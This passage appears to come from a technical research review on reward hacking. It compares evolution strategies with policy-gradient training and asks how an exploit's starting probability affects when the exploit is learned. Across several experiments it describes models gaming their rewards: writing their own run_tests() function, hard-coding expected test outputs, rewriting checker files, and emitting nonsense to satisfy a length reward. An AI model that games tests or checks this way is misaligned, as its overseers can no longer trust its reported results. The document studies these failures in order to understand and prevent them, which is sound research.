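Each update moves the parameters towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below. Each copy uses greedy decoding, which means it always writes its most likely next word, so all the variety comes from the noise in the parameters. A policy gradient instead gets its variety from random choices at every word.

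### The objective

Let R(z) be the reward of the model with parameters z. The perturbed settings follow a bell curve around θ, with density q(z | θ), so a randomly perturbed copy earns on average

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)] = ∫ R(z) q(z | θ) dz.

Only q depends on θ, and its gradient is q(z | θ) · (z − θ)/σ². Since z − θ = σε,

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[R(θ + σε) ε].

The sum in the fourth step estimates this slope from N copies. Replacing Rₙ with Zₙ mainly changes the length of the step. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) points out that REINFORCE rests on the same derivation. Evolution strategies reinforce parameter settings instead of rollouts.

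For a smooth R and small σ, J is approximately R plus σ²/2 times the sum of R's curvatures. At a peak the curvatures are negative, so J falls further below R at a sharp peak than at a flat one. In a forum discussion, one participant objected that evolution strategies and policy gradients estimate the same quantity and should hack rewards equally often, but conceded that this holds only for very small noise. Under greedy decoding, it fails even for very small noise, because a tiny change to the weights almost never changes the most likely next word, so R is flat nearly everywhere. The useful slope comes from copies of the model whose noise is large enough to change what they write.

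### Why narrow regions count for little

Suppose a share v of the perturbed copies exploits. If the exploiting copies earn a on average and the others earn b, then

J = b + v(a − b).

Here v is the volume share defined earlier, where μ is a bell curve of width σ centered on the current parameters. If v is one in a million, an exploit that earns 100 when everything else earns 1 raises J by only about 0.0001.

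The same effect appears when a peak in the reward is narrower than the noise. Suppose the peak is bell-shaped with width w in k directions, and the reward is constant in the others. Averaging over the noise multiplies the peak's height by (w/√(w² + σ²))^k. The table gives this fraction.

| Width of the hill | 1 direction | 10 directions | 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 95% | 59% | 0.5% |
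| σ | 71% | 3% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.1σ | 10% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ |

With ten relevant directions, a hill from honest behavior with height 1 and width 3σ adds 0.59 to the average, while an exploit with height 100 and width 0.1σ adds about 10⁻⁸.

The rescaling objection applies here too. Two parameter settings that behave identically can tolerate very different amounts of noise, so whether an exploit survives the averaging could depend on the scale of its weights.

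### One hit in a thousand draws

The forum participant who suggested that evolution strategies end up in wider basins also raised an exception. Suppose one of 1,000 copies hacks the reward and earns 100, while the others each earn 1. The mean is 1.099 and the standard deviation is about 3.13, so the hacking copy has a z-score of about 31.6 and each of the others about −0.03. The hacking copy then accounts for about 99.9% of the squared length of the update, so training moves almost straight towards it.

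Whether the next batch contains more hits depends on the region's shape. Suppose a copy exploits whenever its noise along one direction exceeds 3.09 standard deviations, which happens once in 1,000 draws. If α = σ/2, the hit moves the parameters by about 0.05σ along this direction, and the chance of a hit rises from 0.10% to about 0.12%. Half of the copies would exploit after an average of roughly 20 updates.

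This does not contradict the table. If one draw in 1,000 hits a region, that region is already fairly large relative to the noise, and it raises J from 1 to about 1.1. The narrowest hill with ten relevant directions would get about one hit in ten billion draws, even with the parameters at its centre. Population size also matters. With 30 copies, only 3% of updates would contain a hit on the one-in-1,000 region, at least initially.

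### Robustness to noise in the parameters

Researchers noticed that evolution strategies favour wide regions before anyone applied them to large language models. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared evolution strategies with gradient ascent on two-parameter landscapes. In one landscape, a path of rising reward narrows towards its highest point. With noise of σ = 0.12, evolution strategies stopped early because too many of the perturbed parameter settings fell off the path. They got further with σ = 0.04, and gradient ascent followed the path to the end. Evolution strategies would therefore miss an exploit at the end of such a path, while a policy gradient could reach it.

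Other landscapes gave less reassuring results. When a strip of zero reward separated the starting point from a better region, gradient ascent stopped at the strip, while evolution strategies with a noise level of σ = 0.18 crossed it because some perturbed copies landed on the far side. On a hill with a hole at its summit, evolution strategies with σ = 0.16 settled in the middle of the hole, where the perturbed copies received a high reward but the unperturbed parameters received none. Engineers normally deploy the unperturbed model, and a high average reward across its perturbed copies does not guarantee that it behaves well.

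Lehman and colleagues also trained simulated humanoids to walk. Policies from evolution strategies withstood parameter noise much better than equally good policies from TRPO, a policy-gradient method, or from a genetic algorithm. This supports the claim about width, but the task was ordinary walking, so the result doesn't show whether exploits are narrower than intended solutions.

### An exploit in Q*bert

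Searching over parameters can find exploits. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks of 1.7 million parameters on eight Atari games. Each update tested 798 perturbed copies of the network for one episode each and moved the parameters to a weighted average of the best 50. In Q*bert, where the player jumps between platforms, this produced two strange strategies.

One policy lured an enemy off the edge instead of completing the level. It jumped off when the enemy was next to it, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the policy repeated the trick indefinitely. Another policy completed the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The game did not advance, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know what caused this bug.

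With the same weights and slightly different starts, the policy scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation episodes. It therefore exploited the bug in at most 27% of episodes, too few to count as an exploiting policy. It still averaged 263,242 points, while the other two training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

These runs did not maximise J exactly, because the weights depended only on the order of the scores. The best copy received about 8% of the total weight whether it beat the next one by ten points or by a million. Ranking therefore removes the exception in which one enormous reward dominates the update, but it did not prevent the exploit, because a copy that triggers the bug still ranks first.

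### Rewarding short answers

The main evidence that evolution strategies reduce reward hacking comes from a small experiment in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. The experimenters trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, using only two questions: what is 3 + 5, and can penguins fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds? The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's response and the shortest correct answer ("8" or "No"), regardless of whether the response was correct.

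They trained each model for 1,000 updates and repeated every setting with four random seeds. GRPO sampled groups of 30 responses to match the 30 copies per update in evolution strategies. They then tested the models on eight other short questions, sampling 20 responses to each. The table gives means and standard deviations for the settings whose average reward exceeded 0.85. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

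| Method | Some runs hacked? | Reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | Yes | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | Yes | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | No | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | No | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | No | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | No | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

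Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when the penalty β for moving away from the original model was small or zero. Models trained with evolution strategies reached a similar reward without any such penalty and never did this. Their results were also much more consistent across seeds.

The figures leave out the models that hacked, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO models that did not. The number of runs that hacked is not reported. Each of these rows has a standard deviation, which requires at least two runs, so probably one or two of the four runs at each setting hacked. That would make two to four hacked runs out of eight for GRPO with a low penalty, compared with none out of eight for evolution strategies at the listed settings. If both methods were equally likely to hack, all the hacked runs would be GRPO runs by chance 23% of the time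 if there were two and 4% if there were four.

The exploit is also mild. The reward is 0 at a difference of 2,000 characters, so responses with an average reward of 0.919 were still about 160 characters off. A model that answered every test question with one meaningless symbol would be at most four characters off and score at least 0.998, higher than every average in the table. But the shortest correct answers score 1, so the meaningless answers would not outscore the best honest policy, whereas an extreme exploit is worrying partly because it can score higher than honest work.

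### Two explanations for one result

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* offers an exploration explanation and a volume explanation. The first is that GRPO samples every word at random, so it has many chances to stumble on a single bad choice, such as a nonsense symbol. The second is that evolution strategies maximise the average reward over a distribution of nearby parameter settings, and the experimenters think a hacked solution usually has few neighbours that also score well.

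The exploration explanation is plausible for this exploit, though parameter noise can make a rare output either harder or easier to find. Suppose the model starts a response with a particular nonsense symbol with probability 0.001. In 1,000 updates with 30 responses each, GRPO would sample the symbol about 30 times, even if training never made it more likely. Under greedy decoding, a copy of the model with noise added to its parameters writes the symbol only if the noise makes it the most likely choice. If the symbol's log-odds vary between copies with a standard deviation of 1, this happens in fewer than three copies in a trillion. With a standard deviation of 3, it happens in about 1% of copies, ten times as often as under GRPO's sampling.

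The volume explanation is not obviously correct. On the arithmetic prompt, any single character earns full reward, so a perturbation that replaces one nonsense symbol with another doesn't lower the reward. To earn it, the model has to stop almost immediately, which it also has to do to give the correct short answer. The hacks as a group could therefore have many high-reward neighbours in parameter space, even if small perturbations easily change which symbol the model outputs.

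The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the two methods also take very different steps. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* proposes a related idea, that parameter noise smooths a jagged reward landscape better than random word choices do, but says direct evidence is still missing.

### How to separate them

To test the volume explanation, an experimenter could take the GRPO checkpoints that hacked, perturb each one 300 times at noise levels from 0.0001 to 0.003 per weight, and record the average reward and the share of nonsense responses at each level. GRPO checkpoints with a similar reward but no hacking would serve as controls and get the same measurements. If parameter settings near a hack tend to score poorly, reward should fall faster around the checkpoints that hacked, and the gap should be clear by σ = 0.001, where evolution strategies avoided hacking. If the two curves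 look alike, the volume explanation fails for this exploit. Models trained with evolution strategies would not work as controls, because GRPO might reach sharper regions of parameter space even without hacking.

Another test would start evolution strategies at a hacked checkpoint. If the averaged objective works against the hack, training should move away from it. If earlier runs lacked the hack only because they failed to reach it, training that starts there should keep it. Nonsense and correct short answers earn nearly the same reward, which complicates this test, so a better version would use an exploit that clearly earns more than correct answers.

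*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a method that combines parameter noise with a policy-gradient objective. It creates perturbed copies of a model, takes one rollout from each, and updates a single student model to make the better rollouts more likely. The copies provide variety, but the student's own neighbours in parameter space do not need to score well. The method normally rewards agreement with the majority answer. If it used the length reward instead, a low rate of hacking would suggest that parameter noise rarely finds nonsense, while a rate like GRPO's would suggest that the averaged objective protects evolution strategies.

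Evidence from ordinary gradient training suggests that the direction of an update may matter as well as the width of a region. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of the parameter updates changed much more in runs that hacked than in clean ones. Restricting the gradients to directions taken from clean training delayed hacking on mathematical tasks. Because the restriction acts on parameters rather than on the choice of words, the delay shows that geometry can affect when hacking starts. It doesn't rule out a role for exploration, because a model that moves more slowly towards an exploit also samples it less often.

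### Later checks on language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* also suggests that models trained with evolution strategies are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails, but later work makes this doubtful. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of abilities it already had. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value, whereas under GRPO it stayed stable.

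Abdi and colleagues also failed to reproduce the large advantage of evolution strategies over GRPO on Countdown. For the same model, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports 37.3% accuracy with evolution strategies and at most 14.8% with GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues measured 53.0% and 56.4%, respectively. They suggest that differences in the GRPO code, the settings or the evaluation may explain the discrepancy. A comparison of reward hacking could be just as sensitive to how well the experimenters set up GRPO.

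Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, attribute much of the difference between the methods to a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the task, so the scores don't guide updates along them and noise accumulates. After T updates of a model with d parameters, the expected squared distance from the start is about α²Td/N. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 100 updates, this gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO.

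In a run of 1,000 updates with N = 30 and α = σ/2, the formula implies a typical drift of 2.9σ along any single direction that does not affect the reward. This drift alone could make an exploit that initially needed noise of 3.09σ in one direction common, or too rare to find in practice. The share v around the starting model is therefore a poor guide to the whole run.

Hoy and colleagues also tested whether the low divergence in the conciseness experiment holds more generally. After training on Countdown alone, the model's outputs had shifted by 0.21 nats under evolution strategies and 0.38 under GRPO. But after further training on mathematics, its chemistry answers shifted by an average of 0.62 nats under evolution strategies and 0.01 under GRPO. The size of the shift varied a lot between seeds. They conclude that evolution strategies do not always produce lower divergence.

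They tested three points on the straight line between the final parameters from evolution strategies and those from GRPO, and found no sharp drop in accuracy. The two methods seem to have reached the same connected region, so at least on these tasks evolution strategies didn't avoid GRPO's basin in favour of a wider one. Neither Hoy and colleagues nor Abdi and colleagues tested reward hacking, and the original result on nonsense answers still seems to lack an independent replication.

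### Picking the best neighbour instead of averaging

Parameters can be searched without averaging. *Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space* presents ExploRLer, which adds a parameter search to PPO or TRPO. The researchers first took ten checkpoints from one iteration of PPO on simulated walking robots, fitted a normal distribution to their parameters and drew 100 new policies from it. They ran each policy for 1,000 episodes. Some of the new policies received higher rewards than any of the checkpoints, so PPO had passed close to better policies without reaching them.

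Every ten iterations, ExploRLer moves candidate parameter settings into the gaps between and around recent checkpoints. It pushes a candidate away from checkpoints that are too close and pulls it toward those further away. It then runs each candidate for three episodes and restarts training from the best one. In most of the control tasks, this led to better policies than PPO or TRPO alone.

Keeping only the best candidate removes the protection that averaging gives. Suppose an exploit occupies 1% of the parameter settings searched and earns far more than anything else. Under evolution strategies, it starts with a weight of 1% in the average. A search that keeps the best of 20 candidates has an 18% chance of finding it, and ten such searches have an 87% chance if the exploit's share stays the same. One success is enough, because training then restarts from the exploiting policy.

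## Does an exploit's starting probability decide whether and when it is learned?

A policy gradient cannot jump to an exploiting policy in this way, because it can only reinforce an exploit that the current policy has sampled. In the two-outcome model, the exploit's starting probability then sets the takeover time. Training a real language model also involves many prompts, shared parameters and an intended task that earns its own reward, and any of these could matter more than the starting probability. To test this, some experimenters plant an exploit whose occurrences they can count exactly and track how it spreads. Others change how often the model hacks before reinforcement learning begins.

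### A hidden reward for one word

The most direct test is in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post by Prime Intellect, a company that sells model training. The experimenters secretly added a reward bonus for every response that contained a chosen word. The prompt didn't ask for the word, so using it was a harmless exploit that a program could count automatically. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step.

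In one set of runs, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The table shows how often each word appeared before training and how many steps passed before half of the stories contained it. The last two columns give the takeover times predicted by the two-outcome model. The predicted time grows roughly as 1/√p₀ if training divides the advantage by the true standard deviation of the reward, and as 1/p₀ if it does not. Each of these columns uses the step size that gives 18 steps for "midnight".

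| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps to half of the stories | Predicted by 1/√p₀ | Predicted by 1/p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 58 | 165 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 41 | 83 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 33 | 56 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rarer words took longer in every case, so the starting probability does matter. Which column should fit depends on how the software computed the advantage. The blog post does not give the formula, but Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms*, a documentation page for its training software, describes the default as the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the runs kept this default, the 1/p₀ column should fit, but it fits poorly. "Copper" took about half as long as predicted, and "forgotten"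 took nearly three times as long as predicted. The square-root column is closer for both words, but it gives only 58 steps for "Tuesday", which was still just short of half after 100 steps.

Another default could explain part of the mismatch. In a later version of the documentation, Prime Intellect describes dropping rollouts with zero advantage and averaging the loss over the rest. If only one group of stories in a batch contained the word, the whole update would then come from that group, undiluted by groups that contribute nothing. Rare words would take over sooner than the 1/p₀ law predicts, as "copper" and "ocean" did. This does not explain why "Tuesday" rose slowly.

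The starting rates are also too imprecise to choose between the two laws. All six are multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that the experimenters counted words in five batches of 128 stories. If so, the rate for "Tuesday" is based on one story, for "copper" on two and for "ocean" on three. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%. The three higher rates are also multiples of 1/128, so they may come from a single batch, in which "midnight" would have appeared just twice.

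If "Tuesday" reached half of the stories just after step 100, the square-root law implies a true starting rate of about 0.05%, and the 1/p₀ law implies about 0.26%. The word would appear exactly once in 640 stories 24% of the time at the first rate and 32% of the time at the second. Prime Intellect also report that the relationship flattens below 1%, but only "copper" and "ocean" support this, and the counts for those two words seem to differ by one story.

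The blog post concludes that training can amplify any exploit whose probability is above zero, but the rarest one tested started at 0.16%. At that rate, a 100-step run would contain about 20 stories with "Tuesday" even if training never reinforced the word. An exploit that starts at one in a million has only a 1.3% chance of appearing in the run's 12,800 rollouts. The post attributes most of the delay for rare words to an early search phase, but the first "Tuesday" should appear after about five steps. Most of the 100 steps would therefore have been spent slowly reinforcing a word the model had already produced.

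"Tuesday" and "copper" may differ in more than starting probability. Copper fits easily into a forest story, for example as a copper key, and rewarding it hardly changed how often other words appeared. When "Tuesday" was rewarded, the share of stories that mentioned iron rose by 20 percentage points and the share that mentioned seven rose by 12, while crystals and lanterns became rarer. The experimenters think the model moved from fairy tales towards more specific adventure stories, where a day of the week is less out of place. If a word requires a different kind of story, a small change in the parameters may shift its log-odds less, which would slow reinforcement even at the same starting probability. Repeating these runs with several thousand stories per word before training could show whether "Tuesday" is learned more slowly than its rarity would predict.

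### Competition from the intended task

Another set of runs kept the starting probability fixed and changed how the intended task was scored. The model had to write about the benefits of exercise while following rules such as using no commas, writing only in lowercase and producing exactly five sentences. A program scored how well it followed the rules, and the total reward was a weighted average of this visible score and a hidden bonus for the word "silver". Every run used the same prompt and bonus, and the runs differed only in how the program turned the rule checks into a visible score.

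| Visible score | Behaviour during training | Steps until half of the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the response passes every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the response passes any check | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

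The same word, at the same starting rate, took twice as long to spread in the slowest run as in the fastest. It spread earliest when the visible task was out of reach or already solved, and latest when the model could still improve at it. The experimenters also tried to block the exploit with a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The rule made hacking easier, because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible score soon stopped improving.

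Under plain policy gradients, the expected gradient of a sum of two rewards is the sum of their expected gradients, so adding a visible reward does not shrink the hidden reward's contribution. This does not fit Prime Intellect's explanation of the pattern, which is that each training step carries little information and a strong visible reward uses most of it up. Dividing by the reward's standard deviation would make the two rewards compete, and so would an optimiser that rescales the whole update. Learning the visible task could also make "silver" rarer directly, as learning a good repair made the doctored test file rarer in the earlier three-outcome example.

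The post gives one figure for each scoring rule, and repeated training runs can differ a lot. In the *SimHack* experiments on coding models, Deng and colleagues did ten training runs for each of several recipes, where a recipe is the starting model, the order of the problems and the training settings. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 24%. With errors that large, the differences between 47, 51 and 58 steps could easily be chance, though the gap between 38 and 77 is more convincing.

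*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that planted several kinds of bias in rewards scored against a written list of criteria. When the model began exploiting a bias varied substantially from one bias to another, and the paper links these differences to how entangled each bias was with the task.

### Hundreds of runs with two coding loopholes

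The *SimHack* experiments are much larger than Prime Intellect's and involve exploits closer to the doctored test file. Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs under 33 recipes, totaling over 19.3 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, using GRPO and usually 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems per step.

In most runs, the prompt named the function that would check the solution, run_tests(), but did not show its code. A model could write its own run_tests(), which the software would then run, and earn the same reward as for a correct solution. In the other runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a model could earn full reward by hard-coding the expected outputs.

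The run_tests() exploit starts out rare. In an earlier experiment with the same loophole and the same 4-billion-parameter model, 0.09% of attempts before training exploited the loophole or tried to. At 256 rollouts per step, that is about one such attempt every four steps. Hacks still came to outnumber correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. This exploit, like others, was learned despite starting below one in a thousand, but it was common enough that every run found it.

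In these runs, a higher starting rate of hacking did not always bring an earlier takeover. Deng and colleagues also changed the order of the training problems while keeping the starting model and the set of problems fixed. Onset, the first step at which half of the rollouts contain the exploit, came 96.6% later on average with four orderings chosen to delay hacking than with four ordinary ones. The exploit's starting probability, averaged over all the problems, was the same for all eight orderings, as was any volume share defined around the starting model.

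This result counts against the starting probability as a sufficient explanation, but not against the exploration explanation as a whole. A policy gradient update depends on what the current policy samples on the current problems. An ordering that begins with problems on which the model rarely hacks reinforces honest solutions first, so p may already have changed by the time the other problems arrive. One ordering that reached onset relatively early put the easiest problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates the hard problems late in training, where hacks compete with fewer correct solutions. Prime Intellect saw the same thing when the model couldn't solve the visible task.

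More rollouts per problem could make onset earlier, which would fit exploration better than volume. But besides finding the exploit more often, more rollouts per group also change how GRPO learns from it. In the two-outcome model, going from 16 to 64 rollouts in a group roughly doubles the speed at which GRPO reinforces a rare exploit, because a lone success gets a larger advantage. Bigger groups also make each update less noisy. Keeping the group size fixed and adding more groups per step would remove the effect on the advantage, but not the reduction in noise.

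In the runs with visible example tests, many of the solutions that earned undeserved reward before training by passing only the examples were ordinary incorrect programs. Clear hard-coding was substantially rarer, but it came to dominate. This is probably because hard-coding works on every problem, so reinforcing it on one problem helps on the others, while each incorrect program is wrong in its own way. If so, the starting probability that matters is that of the general strategy, and counting hacks separately for each problem will underestimate how fast it can spread.

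### A simulator that contains no network

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts onset from the probabilities of behaviours alone. For each programming problem, it keeps the probability that the model's answer is correct, a hack or neither. Every simulated step takes the next problems in the recipe, draws answers at random from these probabilities, and then adjusts the probabilities for all the problems. If xᵢ is the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of hacking on problem i, one step changes it by approximately

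ρ(Aᵢxᵢ + bᵢ).

Here ρ depends on the learning rate. Aᵢ and bᵢ depend on which answers the step sampled and how far their rewards were above or below the average for their problem. A hack on one problem can therefore raise the probability of hacking on another. The simulator cannot derive how strongly each problem affects the others, so Deng and colleagues fitted these effects to real training runs.

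They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe. They then gave it the starting probabilities of the 4-billion-parameter model and simulated eight recipes for that model, 100 times each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for predictions from five real runs of the larger model, as described above. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

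These averages slightly understate both methods' errors. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both errors are exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached onset. Deng and colleagues record such runs as reaching onset at the final step, so a simulator that also predicts no onset has zero error. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

At first, the transfer between models seems to be evidence against volume as the limit. The simulator had no information about how much nearby parameter space exploiting policies occupy, yet it mostly succeeded when moved from the small model to the large one. If onset depended heavily on that amount of space, the simulator should have failed, because the two models have different parameter spaces, and the random perturbations of Qwen models described earlier found useful settings much more often around larger models.

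But the fitted effects may contain some of the geometry. Suppose training reinforces a rollout τ from one problem, with advantage a. To first order, the log-odds zᵢ of hacking on problem i then change by

ηa ∇zᵢ · ∇log π(τ | θ).

The dot product is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. The simulator's bᵢ represents a sum of such terms, so fitting it to real runs indirectly estimates these gradients. The length of ∇zᵢ also determines the nearby share of exploiting policies in the linear formula, where it appears in s = σ‖g‖. Fitting the simulator could therefore provide a quantity for calculating volume, even without measuring volume directly.

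On this reading, the successful transfer means that reinforcement spreads between problems in a similar way in both models. That would not be very surprising, since the models belong to the same family and Deng and colleagues trained both with LoRA. The transfer leaves open whether geometry explains why one exploit takes over faster than another. An experimenter could check this by directly computing the dot products for a few hundred pairs of problems in each model and comparing them with the fitted effects. If they matched, part of the simulator's accuracy would come from local geometry, but from the directions and lengths of gradients rather than the volume of a basin.

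The simulator is less useful for exploits that nobody has seen. The log-odds of a behaviour that never appears are minus infinity, so the software replaces a probability of zero with a small positive number. An exploit absent from all 1,024 initial rollouts on a problem could have a true probability of one in ten thousand or one in a trillion, and the simulator would treat both alike. It also needs data from training runs that contained hacks to learn how hacks spread.

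### Contaminated training examples

Deliberately changing an exploit's starting probability is a stronger test than comparing exploits that happen to differ in it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Countdown-Code*, using a coding version of the Countdown puzzle. The model receives one file with the given numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the code that checks the answer. It can rewrite either file. A program that the model cannot change also checks the arithmetic, so a response counts as a hack if it passes the test as the model left it but does not solve the original puzzle.

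The experimenters first trained eight models directly with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the others got better at the puzzle. The experimenters then repeated the training after a common warm-up phase, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 attempts, and the experimenters kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had passed by hacking, which o4-mini sometimes did when it could not find a real solution.

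After the warm-up, the models still almost never hacked, but reinforcement learning now taught some of them to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack before, hacked in 80–90% of rollouts at their peak and in over 96% of the final evaluation. But Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B remained below 20%.

The warm-up changed much more than the hacking rate, so the experiment needed a control. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacking examples and kept everything else the same. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. In this model, including about 190 hacking examples in the warm-up changed the result from almost no hacking to almost constant hacking.

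In a further experiment, three smaller models each received 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The models given 5% hacks were always the slowest to start hacking. For Llama 3.2 3B, all three mixtures ended with hacking rates of about 80%, so the share of hacks affected only the timing. For the two Qwen models, it also affected where hacking levelled off. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 40%, while the higher shares led to about 45–52%.

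The two experiments suggest that the share of hacking examples matters more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after it saw roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 examples (1.2%), but reached about 80% after 100 hacks among 2,000 (5%). The exploration explanation would predict this, because a model that imitates its examples well should start out hacking at about the rate found in them. A fourfold increase in starting probability would then shorten the takeover time by a factor of two to four, depending on the advantage formula. Alternatively, the many additional honest solutions in the larger set may have made the model better at the puzzle, which would reduce hacking's advantage over solving it honestly.

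The demonstrations may also influence which exploit dominates. After the warm-up, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost exclusively by rewriting the checking code, as o4-mini had done in the examples Khalifa and colleagues describe. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without a warm-up, always changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. Both exploits earn full reward in the same environment, so the reward cannot explain the difference. A natural explanation is that the models sampled different exploits early in training, although they also differ in size.

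*Right in the Right Way* (2026) started from heavier contamination, with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations. A model trained with reinforcement learning on the test result alone quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, kept hacking to a minimum. Khalifa and colleagues similarly held hacking below 20% in their most susceptible model by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each hack. Once an exploit is common enough to be sampled, its reward relative to that of honest work still determines whether training reinforces it.

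### What the demonstrations do to the parameters

None of this isolates the effect of exploration, because training a model to imitate a hack makes it more likely to sample the exploit and also moves its parameters to where more of the nearby policies exploit. Suppose demonstrations raise an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1.2%, while s stays at 2. Under the linear formula for Gaussian noise, the share of nearby policies that exploit then rises from about 3 in a trillion to 1.4%.

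The result rules out some versions of the volume explanation. A volume share defined under the random starting distribution, or around the model before the warm-up, cannot predict that one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would end up hacking almost always and the other almost never. Centring μ on the model after the warm-up predicts the right direction, but only because the exploit is more probable at the new centre, so this supports the exploration explanation at least as much.

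### Prompts that suggest the exploit

A prompt can make an exploit more likely without changing any parameters. The research group EleutherAI used many kinds of reinforcement learning to try to get Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to hack coding tasks. They varied the training settings and the mix of available exploits, and in some runs let the model revise its first attempt. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks. The loopholes and the parameter settings that would exploit them existed with or without that instruction. This supports the exploration explanation, although poorly chosen training settings can also prevent learning.

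Smaller hints have had less consistent effects. In the runs that rewarded "silver", Prime Intellect sometimes added an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours. With the 1-billion-parameter model, hacking took off at step 41 with this instruction and at step 64 without it. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the steps were 53 and 66. The experimenters suggest that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely even when the instruction forbids it. To test this, they would have to count how often the word appeared under each prompt before training. A different instruction, which allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, brought hacking forward to step 51 in the smaller model but prevented it for at least 100 steps in the larger one.

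Even a prompt can change v as well as p, because it alters the input. A model can also learn to hack only when the prompt asks for it. Khalifa and colleagues told the model to exploit the loophole during training, a method called inoculation prompting. Hacking nearly disappeared when they removed the instruction after training, even though the model had been free to practise it throughout.

A cleaner experiment would use the hint only to generate rollouts. The experimenter would tell the model about the loophole, sample rollouts, delete the hint from the record, and update the model as if it had produced them from the ordinary prompt. The update should omit the usual correction for this mismatch, because it would reduce the exploit's influence to match its original low probability. A control run would start from the same checkpoint and use no hint.

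Both runs would start with the same parameters, tasks and volume share, and would differ only in how many exploits appeared in the training samples. If the exploit took over only in the hinted run, and remained after the experimenter returned to ordinary sampling, its rarity must have held it back in the other run. If it faded again despite earning more reward than honest work, the cause would have to be something other than a failure to discover it.

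## Can an exploit become likely without ever having been sampled?

If the exploit's probability stayed at its starting level, the control run in this experiment would probably never sample it. But updates on honest rollouts or easier exploits also change parameters the rare exploit depends on, so its probability can rise or fall before any rollout contains it.

### How one update changes another output

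Suppose the model samples an output y whose reward beats the average by A(y). The policy gradient moves the parameters by ηA(y)∇log π(y), so, as with hacking on different coding problems, the log-probability of any other output x changes to first order by

Δ log π(x) ≈ ηA(y) · ⟨∇log π(x), ∇log π(y)⟩.

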